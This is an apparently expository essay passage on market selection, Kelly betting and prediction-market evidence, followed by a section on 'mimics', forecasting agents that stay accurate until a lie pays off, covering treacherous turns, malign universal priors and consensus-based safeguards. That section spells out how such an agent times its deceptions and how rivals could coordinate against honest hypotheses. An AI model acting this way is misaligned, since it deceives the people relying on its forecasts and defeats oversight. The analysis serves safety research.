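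Under-reaction follows the same mathematics as fractional Kelly betting. Suppose the true probability is 60%, and an under-reacting trader considers only 55% and 70%, moving her beliefs halfway to the Bayesian update each time. She makes the same forecasts as the market of two half-Kelly bettors described earlier, and she outlasts the Bayesian, who settles on 55%. This does not make under-reaction the best rule in general. In *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani compared four learning processes in two cases where the models were wrong, and found it difficult to rank them by long-run performance.

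### Updating errors that average to zero

A trader who considers the true model may still not survive if her updating is noisy. Suppose a Bayesian trader considers the true model and one wrong model, and tracks the log odds between them. Exact updating would add each new piece of evidence to the running total. Instead, each round she is equally likely to overweight the new evidence by 10% and underweight the old total by 10%, or to do the reverse.

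The errors average to zero, but because they multiply, one in each direction leaves the old evidence with 0.9 × 1.1 = 99% of its weight. That weight typically halves about every 140 rounds. Her evidence therefore doesn't accumulate without limit, and a run of unusual outcomes can always shake her confidence in the true model. Easley and colleagues proved that, however small the errors are, her beliefs never converge and her regret grows linearly, which means that any no-regret learner outlasts her.

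The theorem does not specify how fast she loses. With errors of 1%, evidence takes about 14,000 rounds to lose half its weight. She could remain nearly certain of the true model most of the time, so her losses might stay negligible for far longer than most markets last.

### A Bayesian that can recover from a change

Fast convergence also becomes a weakness when the true probabilities change. Suppose an event has a 75% chance for 600 rounds and a 25% chance for the next 300, and a Bayesian considers both models. By round 600, the log odds in favour of 75% are about 330. Each later round reduces them by 0.55 on average, as fast as they grew, so she would need another 600 rounds to consider the two models equally likely. She spends essentially all of the remaining 300 rounds betting on the wrong one. Easley and colleagues use this pattern, with a change two thirds of the way through, to show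 that a single shift can cause linear regret.

Their first repair stops her from ever ruling a model out. After the Bayesian update in round t, she adds 1/t² to the weight of every model and rescales. After 600 rounds, the neglected model has a weight of at least about 1 in 360,000. The log odds against it are at most 12.8, which takes about 23 rounds to reverse instead of 600. The additions shrink so quickly that the total loss they cause stays finite.

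If the true probabilities never change, this trader's regret stays below a constant with high probability. If they switch between models on her list, creating n periods in all, her regret is at most of order n ln T compared with a rival who knew the periods in advance. Such a rival could still drive her out. Easley and colleagues present the update as a way to survive against no-regret learners when conditions shift, but some of those learners also achieve logarithmic regret in such settings. Survival then depends on the constants, which the guarantee does not determine.

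### Knowing when to abandon the list

The second repair is for a trader whose list omits the truth. She follows her Bayesian strategy while running a no-regret algorithm in the background, and records how much log wealth each would have earned. If the Bayesian strategy falls behind by more than a threshold, she switches permanently to the no-regret algorithm. The threshold has to be high enough that bad luck rarely triggers a switch, because a trader who abandons a correct list takes on the no-regret algorithm's growing regret.

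Easley and colleagues set a threshold that grows roughly like √t and depends on the planned number of rounds, T. If the true model is on the list, there is a probability of at least 1 − 1/T that the trader never switches, and her expected regret stays constant. If the true model is not on the list, her regret exceeds the no-regret algorithm's by at most the threshold plus a constant, so her regret grows only slightly faster than √T.

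That keeps the average loss per round small in the long run, but it can cost a trader nearly everything. For example, if the simulated Bayesian who considered 80%, 90% and 30% starts with equal weights, has a horizon of 10,000 rounds and uses Laplace's rule as the fallback, her threshold at the end is about 1,760. When the event happens 70% of the time, she is only about 278 behind by then, so she hasn't switched. But a gap of 278 in log wealth means the fallback would have made her e²⁷⁸ times richer.

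A much lower, constant threshold of ln 30,000, or about 10.3, would give the same protection against false switches. Suppose one of the Bayesian's three models is drawn at random, each with her starting weight of one third, and generates the outcomes. The fallback's wealth divided by hers is then a martingale, so by Ville's inequality the chance that this ratio ever reaches 30,000 times its starting value is at most 1 in 30,000. The chance is therefore at most 1 in 10,000 whichever of the three models is true. The simulated Bayesian would cross this threshold after about 430 rounds.

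### What each extra parameter costs

Even if two Bayesians both include the truth among their models and update without error, one may not survive. Blume and Easley describe traders who each consider a continuous range of models instead of a short list. All of them are equally patient and learn the true probabilities, but those with more parameters to estimate vanish.

After t rounds, the squared error of an estimated parameter is typically proportional to 1/t. This error lowers a trader's log wealth by about 1/(2t) in the next round, and these losses add up to about ½ ln t. A trader who estimates d parameters therefore falls behind a fully informed one by about (d/2) ln t in log wealth. If one trader estimates one parameter and another estimates three, the gap between them grows like ln t, so after 10,000 rounds the first is richer by a factor of order 10,000. The exact factor also depends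 on chance, the true probabilities and the traders' priors.

For example, suppose a four-sided die lands on its first face 40% of the time and on each of the others 20% of the time. One trader knows that the other three faces are equally likely, so she has only one probability to estimate, while a second trader has to estimate three. If both start with uniform priors and equal wealth, and the faces come up exactly as often as expected, the first trader is about 2,300 times as rich as the second after 10,000 rounds and 23,000 times as rich after 100,000.

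Blume and Easley point out that this difference would disappear in an average over time, because both traders' forecasts converge to the truth and their average log scores per round converge to the same value. Survival depends on how the traders' total log-score losses compare, including losses from mistakes made long ago, so a trader can eventually become accurate and still not survive.

The trader who estimates one parameter has an advantage only because her assumption is true. If the other three faces have chances of 19%, 20% and 21%, she loses about 0.0005 of log wealth per round by treating them as equal. She still gains wealth at first, but the trader who estimates all three parameters overtakes her after roughly 16,500 rounds.

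## When inaccurate traders survive or win

Accurate traders win in complete markets if everyone is equally patient, total consumption has an upper bound, and the same people trade forever. When one of these conditions fails, a trader with worse beliefs can survive and may even end up with everything.

### Patience and saving

A trader's survival index is the logarithm of her discount factor minus the relative entropy of her beliefs, so enough patience can make up for wrong beliefs. Suppose again that an event has a 60% chance, that one trader believes 60% and another 70%, and that both value consumption by its logarithm. The accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.95, so she spends 5% of her wealth each period. The other has a discount factor of 0.98 and spends 2%. Her wrong belief lowers the logarithm of her wealth relative to the accurate trader's by 0.0226 a period, but her lower spending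 raises it by 0.0311. Her relative wealth therefore doubles about every 81 periods, and the price moves to 70%. The accurate trader prefers to consume early, so by her own standards she has not made a mistake.

A trader can lose even if her survival index exactly equals that of several more patient rivals. Blume and Easley show that if there are at least four possible outcomes and her beliefs lie between those of her rivals, she almost surely vanishes, because large chance fluctuations in the outcomes always favour one of the rivals over her.

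Paying dividends can ruin firms in a similar way. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner (1999) in which firms that maximise the expected discounted value of their dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while other rules give a firm some chance of lasting forever. If new firms are diverse enough, practically none of the firms that survive for a long time will have been maximising profits.

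### When a bet is missing

Accurate traders can also lose to equally patient rivals if the market doesn't offer the right bet. In an example by Blume and Easley, each period could bring one of two states, but only the first ever occurs. One trader knows this, while another is certain that the second state will occur. The only asset in the market returns $2 per dollar invested in the first state and $3 in the second, so the informed trader expects to double her money while the other expects to triple his.

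Both have the same discount factor and the same utility function, under which people save more when they expect a higher return. With the numbers in the example, each trader's best plan is to save a fraction R/8 of wealth, where R is the return per dollar that he or she expects. The informed trader saves 25% and the optimist 37.5%. Both hold the same asset, so both actually earn a return of 2. After each period the informed trader has half of her previous wealth and the optimist has three quarters of his. If they are equally rich at date 1, the informed trader's share of their combined wealth at date t is

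1 / (1 + (3/2)^(t−1)).

Her share is 40% at date 2, 16.5% at date 5 and 1.7% at date 11.

If the market also offered an asset that paid only in the second state, the informed trader could sell it to the optimist and never have to pay him. In Blume and Easley's more complicated version, both traders consider both states possible, and the optimist vanishes once such an asset exists. They concede that the example is contrived, but they also cite Beker and Chattopadhyay (2006), who studied markets with only money and one risky asset. In those markets, it is common for some trader to lose everything, and beliefs do not determine which one.

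Inaccurate traders can also survive when bets settle too rarely. In *Speculation and survival in financial markets*, Kováč (2005) studied an asset that pays a single dividend after a series of public signals about the dividend's likely size. Traders who anticipate future prices speculate on them after every signal, and the less accurate ones lose their wealth before the dividend arrives. Naive traders act as if no more signals were coming. If their beliefs never change, they have no reason to trade again after their first purchases, so all of them survive, however wrong they are.

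### A portfolio rule for incomplete markets

Accurate investors can still win in an incomplete market if everybody saves at the same rate. Researchers in evolutionary finance study this by comparing investment rules by the wealth they accumulate, without asking what the investors want. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain, a 30% chance of cloud and a 20% chance of sun, and investors can buy shares in two companies. Company A earns 90% of the companies' total payoff when it rains, half when it is cloudy and nothing when it is sunny. Company B earns the rest. The market is incomplete because no combination of the two shares amounts to a bet on cloud alone. A's expected share of the total payoff is

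0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 60%.

The rule is to put 60% of one's wealth in A and 40% in B, whatever the prices are. If a rival with equal wealth splits her money evenly, the two investors together spend 55% on A and 45% on B. The investor who follows the rule gets 54.5% of A's shares and 44.4% of B's. This investor's share of total wealth becomes 53.5% after rain, 49.5% after cloud and 44.4% after sun, so the logarithm of that share rises by about 0.008 a period on average.

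*Market Selection and Survival of Investment Strategies* (Amir, Evstigneev and colleagues, 2002) proves that an investor who follows this rule eventually owns everything, even if rivals adjust their portfolios to past events. The result also holds when the odds depend on the current state of the world, as long as she uses the right odds for that state. The theorem assumes that assets last one period, nobody can sell assets they do not own, and everyone reinvests all their wealth. The last assumption excludes the optimist's advantage in the previous example.

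An inaccurate trader is driven out only if her portfolio also keeps differing from the market portfolio, which contains the same fraction of every asset's supply. An investor who always holds the market portfolio keeps a constant share of total wealth, so she can survive without knowing anything about the payoffs.

Massari, who showed how copying the richest trader can lead to ruin, also studied a trader who adopts the market price as her belief. Suppose all traders are equally patient, total consumption is constant, and the lead keeps changing among the other traders. The trader who copies the price then ends up with all the wealth if everyone is more risk-averse than a trader with logarithmic utility, but her share shrinks to zero if everyone is less risk-averse. This happens because disagreement among the others affects how much they want to save, which changes the interest rate at which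 she can buy future consumption.

### Noise traders and expected returns

Economists call people who trade on uninformative signals noise traders. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in two papers that such traders could remain important. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990) showed that noise traders can earn higher expected returns than rational traders because they hold more risk. That model fixed the number of noise traders in advance, so it could not establish whether they would survive. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991) modelled traders who underestimate the risk specific to each asset and therefore take too much of it. It argued that almost every such trader eventually falls behind, but a lucky few grow rich so fast that the group's share of total wealth rises.

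The earlier bets at even odds, with a 60% chance of winning, show how expected return and survival can come apart. The Kelly stake of 20% raises a bettor's expected wealth by 4% a round. An overconfident bettor who believes the chance is 70% stakes 40% and raises her expected wealth by 8%. A third bettor stakes everything, for an expected gain of 20% a round. If each starts with $1, the results are:

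| Stake | Average after 5 rounds | Median after 5 rounds | Best case after 5 rounds | Average after 500 rounds | Median after 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Kelly) | $1.22 | $1.11 | $2.49 | $330 million | $23,600 |
| 40% | $1.47 | $0.99 | $5.38 | $5 × 10¹⁶ | $0.29 |
| 100% | $2.49 | $0 | $32 | $4 × 10³⁹ | $0 |

Suppose 1,000 people follow each strategy, and everyone's bets are independent. After five rounds, about 78 of those who stake everything still have money. They are the richest of all 3,000 people, with $32 each, and their group has about twice as much money as the Kelly bettors. Anyone who selected the richest bettors at this point would choose people with a ruinous strategy. By round 20, all 1,000 people who stake everything are very likely broke. After 500 rounds, a typical Kelly bettor has about $23,600, while a typical overconfident one has lost most of her dollar.

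The huge averages in the table come from extremely rare winning streaks. The chance of winning 500 bets in a row is about 1 in 10¹¹¹, so a group whose members stake everything on every bet would need roughly 10¹¹¹ people for one of them to be likely to survive.

Blume and Easley found the same problem in the 1991 argument. Their simplified version has equal numbers of informed and overconfident traders, each betting on a separate coin. If the number of traders goes to infinity first, each group's wealth per person equals its expected value in every round, and the overconfident group's share of total wealth approaches one as the rounds continue. If the number of traders stays fixed, however large, the informed group's share approaches one as the rounds continue. Blume and Easley argue that only the second calculation describes a real market, because real markets have a finite number of traders.

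Their argument is about the very long run, and a large group can stay ahead for a while. After 20 rounds, a million people who stake everything would together have about 17 times as much money as a million Kelly bettors, although only about 37 of them would have any left. The 1991 model also took prices as given. Blume and Easley point out that if noise traders came to own most of the market, their beliefs would determine the prices, and accurate traders might profit by betting against them.

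### Growing economies and other preferences

Attitudes to risk begin to affect who survives if the economy keeps growing. Suppose total consumption grows at a rate g and each trader has constant relative risk aversion γ, where logarithmic utility corresponds to γ = 1. A calculation by Blume and Easley implies that the trader with the highest value of

ln β − D(p‖q) − γg

dominates, where q is her belief. If g is 2%, an equally patient but accurate trader with γ = 3 loses 0.06 from the last term. A trader who believes 70% when the truth is 60% and has γ = 1 loses 0.0226 for her wrong belief and 0.02 from the last term, or 0.0426 in total. She therefore takes over the market.

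A trader with a high γ dislikes uneven consumption, so when she expects to be richer later, she spends more now and saves less. Blume and Easley point out that the same thing would happen in an economy without uncertainty, so calling γ "risk aversion" is misleading here. Yan (2008) also found that risk attitudes affect survival in growing economies through saving. If the economy shrinks fast enough, the trader with the higher γ has the advantage.

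An inaccurate trader can lose nearly all her wealth and still distort prices permanently. Massari explains that this may happen in the markets studied in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross, Wang and Westerfield, 2006), where people consume only at the end, if the trader is overconfident about assets that pay off in extremely unlikely events. *Market Selection*, a later paper by the same four economists, looked for the general conditions under which selection works and concluded that it does if total consumption or relative risk aversion is bounded, but that this result does not extend much further. The traders it compared share the same preferences, so it does not contradict the example with γ = 1 and γ = 3.

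In the models so far, γ determines both how much risk a trader accepts and how willing she is to postpone consumption. Recursive preferences, which economists often use to explain asset prices, separate the two. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, found that two traders with different beliefs can both survive under these preferences, and that in some cases the less accurate one dominates. When one trader has little wealth, the other's beliefs largely determine prices. Many bets therefore look very profitable to the poorer trader, and if she is willing to postpone consumption, she saves more to take advantage of them. Her extra saving can outweigh the losses from her wrong beliefs.

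Traders may also survive by not betting. Blume and Easley describe work by Condie (2008) on traders who consider a set of probabilities and judge each portfolio by the one that is worst for it. If total consumption is certain and the true probability is in the set, such a trader can decline every bet and survive without affecting prices. If total consumption is risky, somebody has to bear the risk, and Condie found that this trader loses out to one with correct beliefs.

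### Very many small traders

In *Market selection in large economies*, Massari (2019) found a case in which accurate traders vanish but prices become accurate anyway. An urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. In each period, traders bet on the colour of a ball drawn at random, which then goes back into the urn with another ball of the same colour. Skilled traders can see inside the urn, so they always know the true chance of red. Each unskilled trader sticks to one estimate of that chance, but there are infinitely many of them, and their estimates cover every value between 0 and 1.

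The fraction of red balls in the urn changes a lot at first but gradually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Wherever it settles, some unskilled traders have believed in that fraction from the start. Massari calls them lucky because, before the first draw, each one's belief had zero probability of being exactly right. They gain wealth from the other unskilled traders.

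As a group, the unskilled traders are as accurate as the skilled ones, because the fraction of red balls in the urn always equals the forecast of Laplace's rule, which starts with equal weight on every fixed chance. The group that saves more therefore wins. Most unskilled traders think the market is badly mispriced and expect large profits, which leads them to save more if γ is below 1.

The effect is slow. If γ is one half, the groups start with equal consumption, and the draws split evenly between red and white, the skilled group's share of consumption falls to about 15% after 100 rounds and 1.7% after 10,000. Prices still converge to the right values, because one more ball hardly changes the mix of colours once the urn holds many, and the lucky traders' fixed belief is by then almost exactly correct.

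With a finite number of traders, the usual theorem applies and the skilled group eventually wins, but this may take a very long time. If the unskilled traders held 1,000 evenly spaced beliefs, one belief would always be within 0.05 percentage points of the urn's final composition, and an error that small would typically take millions of rounds to matter.

### Short lives and new entrants

Selection also has less time to work if traders leave the market and others replace them. In the earlier example, two Kelly bettors believe 60% and 70% when the true probability is 60%. If they start with equal wealth and retire after 20 bets, the less accurate one finishes richer in a quarter of cases. If two newcomers with the same beliefs and $50 each then replace them, the price starts again at 65% before wealth has had time to concentrate with the more accurate bettor.

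*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) models an economy in which half a million people bet on whether a public signal will be optimistic or pessimistic. The signal's true probability is the unweighted average of everyone's opinions. When people live forever and learn from every signal, almost all disagreement disappears after 75 rounds. When people die and are replaced by newcomers with random opinions, disagreement never ends.

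In this second version, a few people who make bold bets and win become extremely rich. The price therefore follows their opinions instead of converging to the true probability. But the model doesn't isolate the effect of short lives, because people's opinions also determine the events they bet on.

### Who profits on prediction markets

Real prediction markets combine several of these conditions, since newcomers keep arriving, many people bet money they earned elsewhere, and records are short. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analysed 588 million trades on Polymarket, the largest of these markets, in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026) and found that the top 1% of profitable users made 76.5% of the profits. In an interview for Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), three of the researchers said about 40% of users are in profit.

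It is harder to tell how many of the winners are skilled. Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2026) examined 1.7 million Polymarket accounts from 2023 to 2025. According to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*, they classified only 3.14% of all accounts, and only 12% of the most profitable ones, as skilled winners. About 60% of the lucky winners later began to lose money. The Jerusalem Post reports that 44% of accounts classified as skilled remained so, and that prices were closer to the result when skilled traders and market makers did more of the trading. Akey and colleagues are more cautious about skill. They found that monthly performance persisted only modestly, which they think may reflect which accounts stayed in the sample.

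Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tend to post offers and wait for others to accept them, while unsuccessful traders accept offers already available. Traders who post offers could profit from the gap between buying and selling prices without forecasting well. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) tested this on Polymarket bets about whether Bitcoin would rise or fall over five minutes. In about 24 hours of trading, traders who persistently posted offers made 91.4% of their profit by holding the winning side at settlement. They ended $45,300 ahead, while ordinary traders ended $66,700 behind. This is evidence that they held better positions, but it comes from a single day and one type of contract.

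Prices can be accurate even when most traders lose. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* examined trading on the exchange Kalshi in the month before the 2024 US election. People who made a single trade lost 55.9% of their money on average, while those with more than 5,000 trades gained 1.5%. These frequent traders made up 0.2% of users but accounted for 78.7% of trading volume. In the national race, Kalshi's average Brier score was 0.185, better than the 0.241 to 0.252 of three forecasting models based on polls.

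The study also compared markets with different limits on how much people could bet. PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, scored 0.219 in the national race, worse than all four markets without a cap. Kalshi's contracts for individual House districts attracted only $236,000 in total, and their prices were less accurate than FiveThirtyEight's poll-based forecasts. Both findings fit the idea that prices improve when well-informed traders can bet large sums. But the national comparison depends on one result, Donald Trump's win, so any forecaster that gave him a higher chance scored better. Of the money bet by people who made a single trade, 73% had gone to Kamala Harris.

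Some apparently bad habits also persist. Bettors in many markets overpay for unlikely outcomes, and *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) tests for this on Polymarket. Purchases at prices below 10 cents lost 19.3% overall, although the margin of error included zero. With related contracts grouped and each group given equal weight, the same purchases gained 4.1%. The tenth of accounts with the strongest past preference for such bets went on to make 26.6% of the next month's purchases at these prices. Their returns were about the same as those of other longshot buyers, so the data do not show that people with this habit are especially poor forecasters.

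Most users risk too little for losses to force them out. Pew Research Center (2026) followed 11,989 Polymarket accounts for six weeks and found that the typical user made 46 trades, with an average value of $6.50. A user who loses a few hundred dollars can replace the money from her next pay cheque, whereas a Kelly bettor in the models can bet only what she has left.

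## Agents that are accurate only while it pays

An agent that wants to mislead people can first build influence by being accurate. Such an agent, here called a mimic, reports exactly what a truthful agent would until it meets a question on which misleading people is worth more to it than the influence it would lose. Writers on AI alignment call this change a treacherous turn. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski applies the term to any system that performs well in training and then competently pursues unwanted goals after deployment, whether or not it intended to deceive anyone.

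### A perfect record and one lie

Suppose a truthful agent and a mimic each hold half the weight in a joint forecast, under the organiser's rule from the rain example. As long as their reports match, every outcome multiplies both weights by the same number, so each agent keeps half. No other rule based only on reports and outcomes can distinguish them either, as with Dan and the honest expert.

The agents then face a question on which the true chance is 99%. The truthful agent says 0.99 and the mimic says 0.01, so the joint forecast is 0.50. If the event happens, the mimic's weight falls to 0.5 × 0.01 / 0.50 = 1%, but people have already acted on the wrong forecast. There is a 1% chance that the event does not happen, in which case the mimic ends up with 99% of the weight.

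Earlier selection can make the lie more damaging. Suppose these two began among ten equally weighted forecasters, and the other eight were honest but usually less accurate. If the mimic told this lie on the first day and the other nine all said 0.99, the joint forecast would be 0.89. After the rule has removed the other eight, the same lie lowers the joint forecast to 0.50.

If a mimic (an agent that is accurate only while accuracy benefits it) expects a lie to cut its share of influence from 50% to about 2%, and each percentage point is worth $10,000 to it, the lie costs it about $480,000. It stays accurate on every question where lying could gain it less than that. Making influence more valuable deters lies with small gains but not those with the largest. A mimic that expects its operators to replace it soon has little to lose and may lie for a small gain.

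A longer record doesn't solve the problem. If an agent has answered 1,000 questions without lying, a standard statistical estimate puts its rate of lying below about 0.3%. But that estimate holds only if the next question is a random draw from the same pool, and the mimic chooses when to lie. Test questions can expose it only if it cannot tell them apart from the questions it is waiting to lie about.

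### What the regret bound limits

If the event happens on the question where the mimic lies, the joint forecast has a log loss of 0.693, against 0.010 for the truthful agent. The difference of 0.683 is just within the regret bound of ln 2 (0.693) for an agent that starts with half the weight. Averaged over 1,000 questions, the difference is less than 0.0007 per question, so the joint forecast's overall record still looks excellent.

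The bound limits how often this can happen. Suppose a truthful agent starts with a millionth of the weight and mimics hold the rest. On each important question, mimics with half the total weight lie while everyone else says 99%. The joint forecast is 50%, and the truthful agent's share nearly doubles each time the event happens. After about 20 such questions, it holds most of the weight. But the mimics choose those questions, and the bound does not limit the harm from any of them.

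The organiser could instead count errors on important questions more heavily. If the most important question counts M times as much as an ordinary one, a suitably adjusted rule keeps the weighted regret below M ln(1/w), where w is the truthful agent's starting share. This bound still allows a serious error on the most important question.

Under other scoring rules, a malicious agent can have a lasting effect on the forecast's average accuracy. In *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020) studied a forecaster that uses this algorithm to combine two experts, and whose loss is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. One expert is honest and right with a fixed probability, for example 90%. The other knows every outcome in advance and tries to increase the forecaster's loss. If the malicious expert must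 choose all its lies before the start, the forecaster's long-run average loss is at most 10%, the honest expert's error rate. If it can react to events, it can keep the average above 10%, though not above 19%. Bayraktar and colleagues also showed that an adaptive version of the algorithm removes this extra loss in the long run.

### The traders of logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price serves as the statement's probability, as in the Kelly bettors' market. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proofs. The prices meet the "logical induction criterion" if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

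For example, suppose the market charges 50 cents for a share in each statement of the form "this digit of π is a 7". If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sells every share gains an average of 40 cents per share and can continue forever. Prices that meet the criterion must therefore approach 10 cents, unless an efficient method can predict the digits better. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) argues more generally that if prices never reflected a pattern that an efficient program can find, a clever trader could exploit it.

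Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can produce such prices. For any trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. Each day, the algorithm adds more traders to a combined "supertrader" and searches for prices that the supertrader cannot exploit. In the limit, the resulting probabilities become logically consistent and reflect every pattern that an efficient trader could exploit.

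None of this requires the traders to be honest. *Bounded oracle induction* describes a variant in which the bets reward traders for moving the price in the right direction rather than for reporting what they believe.

But the criterion does not prevent individual prices from being wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a market that meets it will still meet it after someone changes the prices on any finite number of days. A trader that had grown influential through accurate bets could push one important price far from the truth, and the market would still meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm wastes computing power and may converge very slowly, and they call it "ultimately impractical".

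### Malign hypotheses in a universal prior

The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, is an idealised way to predict any sequence of data. It combines the predictions of all possible computer programs and halves a program's starting weight for every extra bit of length. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), if a program without randomness generates a sequence of zeros and ones, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that generates it.

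Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that mimics could hold much of the weight in this prior. A short program can describe a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves. Its inhabitants might realise that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions, and want to influence those decisions. They could arrange for their universe to output the data those people observe, and then something false at a crucial moment. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops the argument with further examples.

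The argument depends on whether the mimic's program is short enough. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth calls the predictors' universe Predictoria and the hostile one Adversaria. An honest program has to specify Predictoria's physics and the place where somebody records the data. A malign program has to specify Adversaria's physics and one of the simulations that its inhabitants run. Because those inhabitants simulate only places where somebody makes important decisions, the malign program saves the bits that the honest one needs to single out such a place. Wyeth is unsure whether this saving makes up for the bits needed to describe Adversaria.

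A small difference in program length would matter a great deal. If the malign program is ten bits shorter than the honest one, it starts with 1,024 times the weight and keeps that advantage while their predictions match. If the true probability of an event is 0.99 and the malign program predicts 0.01, the combined prediction is about 0.011. After the event happens, the malign program still holds 91% of the weight. If it makes a second false prediction of the same kind, the combined prediction is still only 0.096, and the honest program outweighs it only after that second event happens.

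Wyeth doubts that the universal prior is malign in practice. Adversaria must be simple and have enough computing power for the simulations, and intelligent life must evolve there fairly early. Its inhabitants must also care about influencing other universes, and may have to coordinate with other civilisations trying to do the same. Wyeth adds that crucial moments with short descriptions eventually become rare, so the predictor should learn that nobody is interfering, though this may take many years.

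Sceptics can also object that beings inside a program cannot observe how the program turns events in their universe into output, so they would not know how to change its predictions. Defenders of the argument answer that an advanced civilisation could try many possible channels with few resources and would need only a few to work.

A commenter on Wyeth's post defended a version of the prior that limits the length and running time of programs, arguing that its total prediction error is still bounded. Another replied that a mimic also has a very low average error and "can time their deliberately-incorrect predictions carefully". The bound therefore does not answer Christiano's argument.

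It is also unclear how far the argument applies to predictors that people could build. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that defenders' replies to two older problems are in tension. The first problem is that the prior depends on the machine used to measure program length, and defenders reply that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate. The second is that no computer can calculate the prior exactly, and they reply that computable approximations exist.

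### Acting only when the leading hypotheses agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes a learner that asks for help when plausible hypotheses disagree. The learner tries to act as a human demonstrator would, and gives each hypothesis about her behaviour a Bayesian weight. It counts a hypothesis as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. For each possible action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and takes the action with that probability. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the demonstrator to choose.

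Suppose there are two leading hypotheses, one true and one a mimic. If both give one action 80% and the other 20%, the learner never asks the demonstrator. If the true hypothesis gives 99% and 1% while the mimic gives 1% and 99%, the lowest probability for each action is 1%, so the learner asks 98% of the time. The action that the demonstrator would take 1% of the time then occurs just under 2% of the time, compared with 50% if the learner had averaged the two hypotheses.

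The guarantee assumes that the learner's list of hypotheses includes the true one, which correctly describes the demonstrator. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the chance that it ever drops out of the leading group is at most α/w, by the same martingale argument used for an accurate trader. With w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, this chance is at most 1%. As long as the true hypothesis stays in the leading group, the learner is no more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action on its own.

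Cohen and colleagues also proved that the learner asks less and less often, and that events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the learner. But their bounds are very loose. With two actions and the values of w and α above, the bound on unlikely events is informative only when the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below roughly e^(−3,600,000).

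The learner did much better in the paper's simulated example than these bounds suggest. It started with about half a million hypotheses and imitated a travel agent choosing restaurants for three demanding clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or in about 4% of the cases where a client needed a restaurant, and no client left. However, the example included no hypotheses that mimic accurate ones until a good moment to mislead.

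Mimics could make the learner ask for help far more often. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's post about the work, a commenter imagined N equally weighted hypotheses, all but one of them bad. If each bad hypothesis gives a wrong prediction on a different occasion, the learner has to ask for help about N times. With a million hypotheses, a weighted average would barely change when one of them was wrong, but it could give about 20 badly wrong answers if large groups of mimics were wrong together. The consensus rule avoids those errors but may need a million requests for help.

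Cohen replied that early observations would eliminate many hypotheses at once, and that the number of requests after that would depend on the ratio of the mimics' total weight to the weight of the truth. The commenter answered that if the honest hypothesis were 100 bits longer than a mimic, this ratio could be around 2¹⁰⁰, which would make the method unworkable.

Cohen expected mimics to be longer, because a mimic has to work out the truth and also decide when to lie. But the commenter pointed out that a short program can generate a longer one and then run it, so a mimic might find the honest hypothesis by reasoning and need fewer bits than a direct description of it. Neither of them proved which kind of program is shorter.

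Another objection was that mimics could cooperate by all predicting correctly until the true hypothesis dropped out of the leading group. The α/w limit makes this unlikely if α is small enough, but with a smaller α the learner consults more hypotheses and may ask for help more often. Commenters also pointed out that developers do not train neural networks by exact Bayesian updating. Training usually produces one network, and running many alternatives alongside it could take a great deal of compute.

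### Agreement between generative models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply a similar idea to models that generate text or images. Their method does not use past performance. It assumes that at least s of k models are safe on the current request, without knowing which ones. It picks a model at random, generates an output, and calculates the probability that each of the k models would have produced it. It then accepts the output with probability

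average of the s lowest probabilities / average of all k probabilities.

If the procedure rejects the output, it tries again, up to R times, and then gives no answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

With the truthful agent and the mimic, k = 2 and s = 1. If R = 1, the method gives each answer with probability 1% and abstains 98% of the time, as often as Cohen's learner would ask for help. If R = 10, it abstains 82% of the time and gives the wrong answer 9% of the time, just under the guaranteed limit of 10%. The mimic cannot push the error above this limit, but it can make the method abstain most of the time.

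Even safe language models can express the same idea in many ways, so their outputs may overlap very little. Kalai and colleagues warn that this would make abstention common. The guarantee also covers each request separately, so small leaks of secret information can add up over many requests. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that the method becomes much weaker when an adversary controls the unsafe models. It proposes a version that tracks acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and excludes models identified as unsafe for the task.

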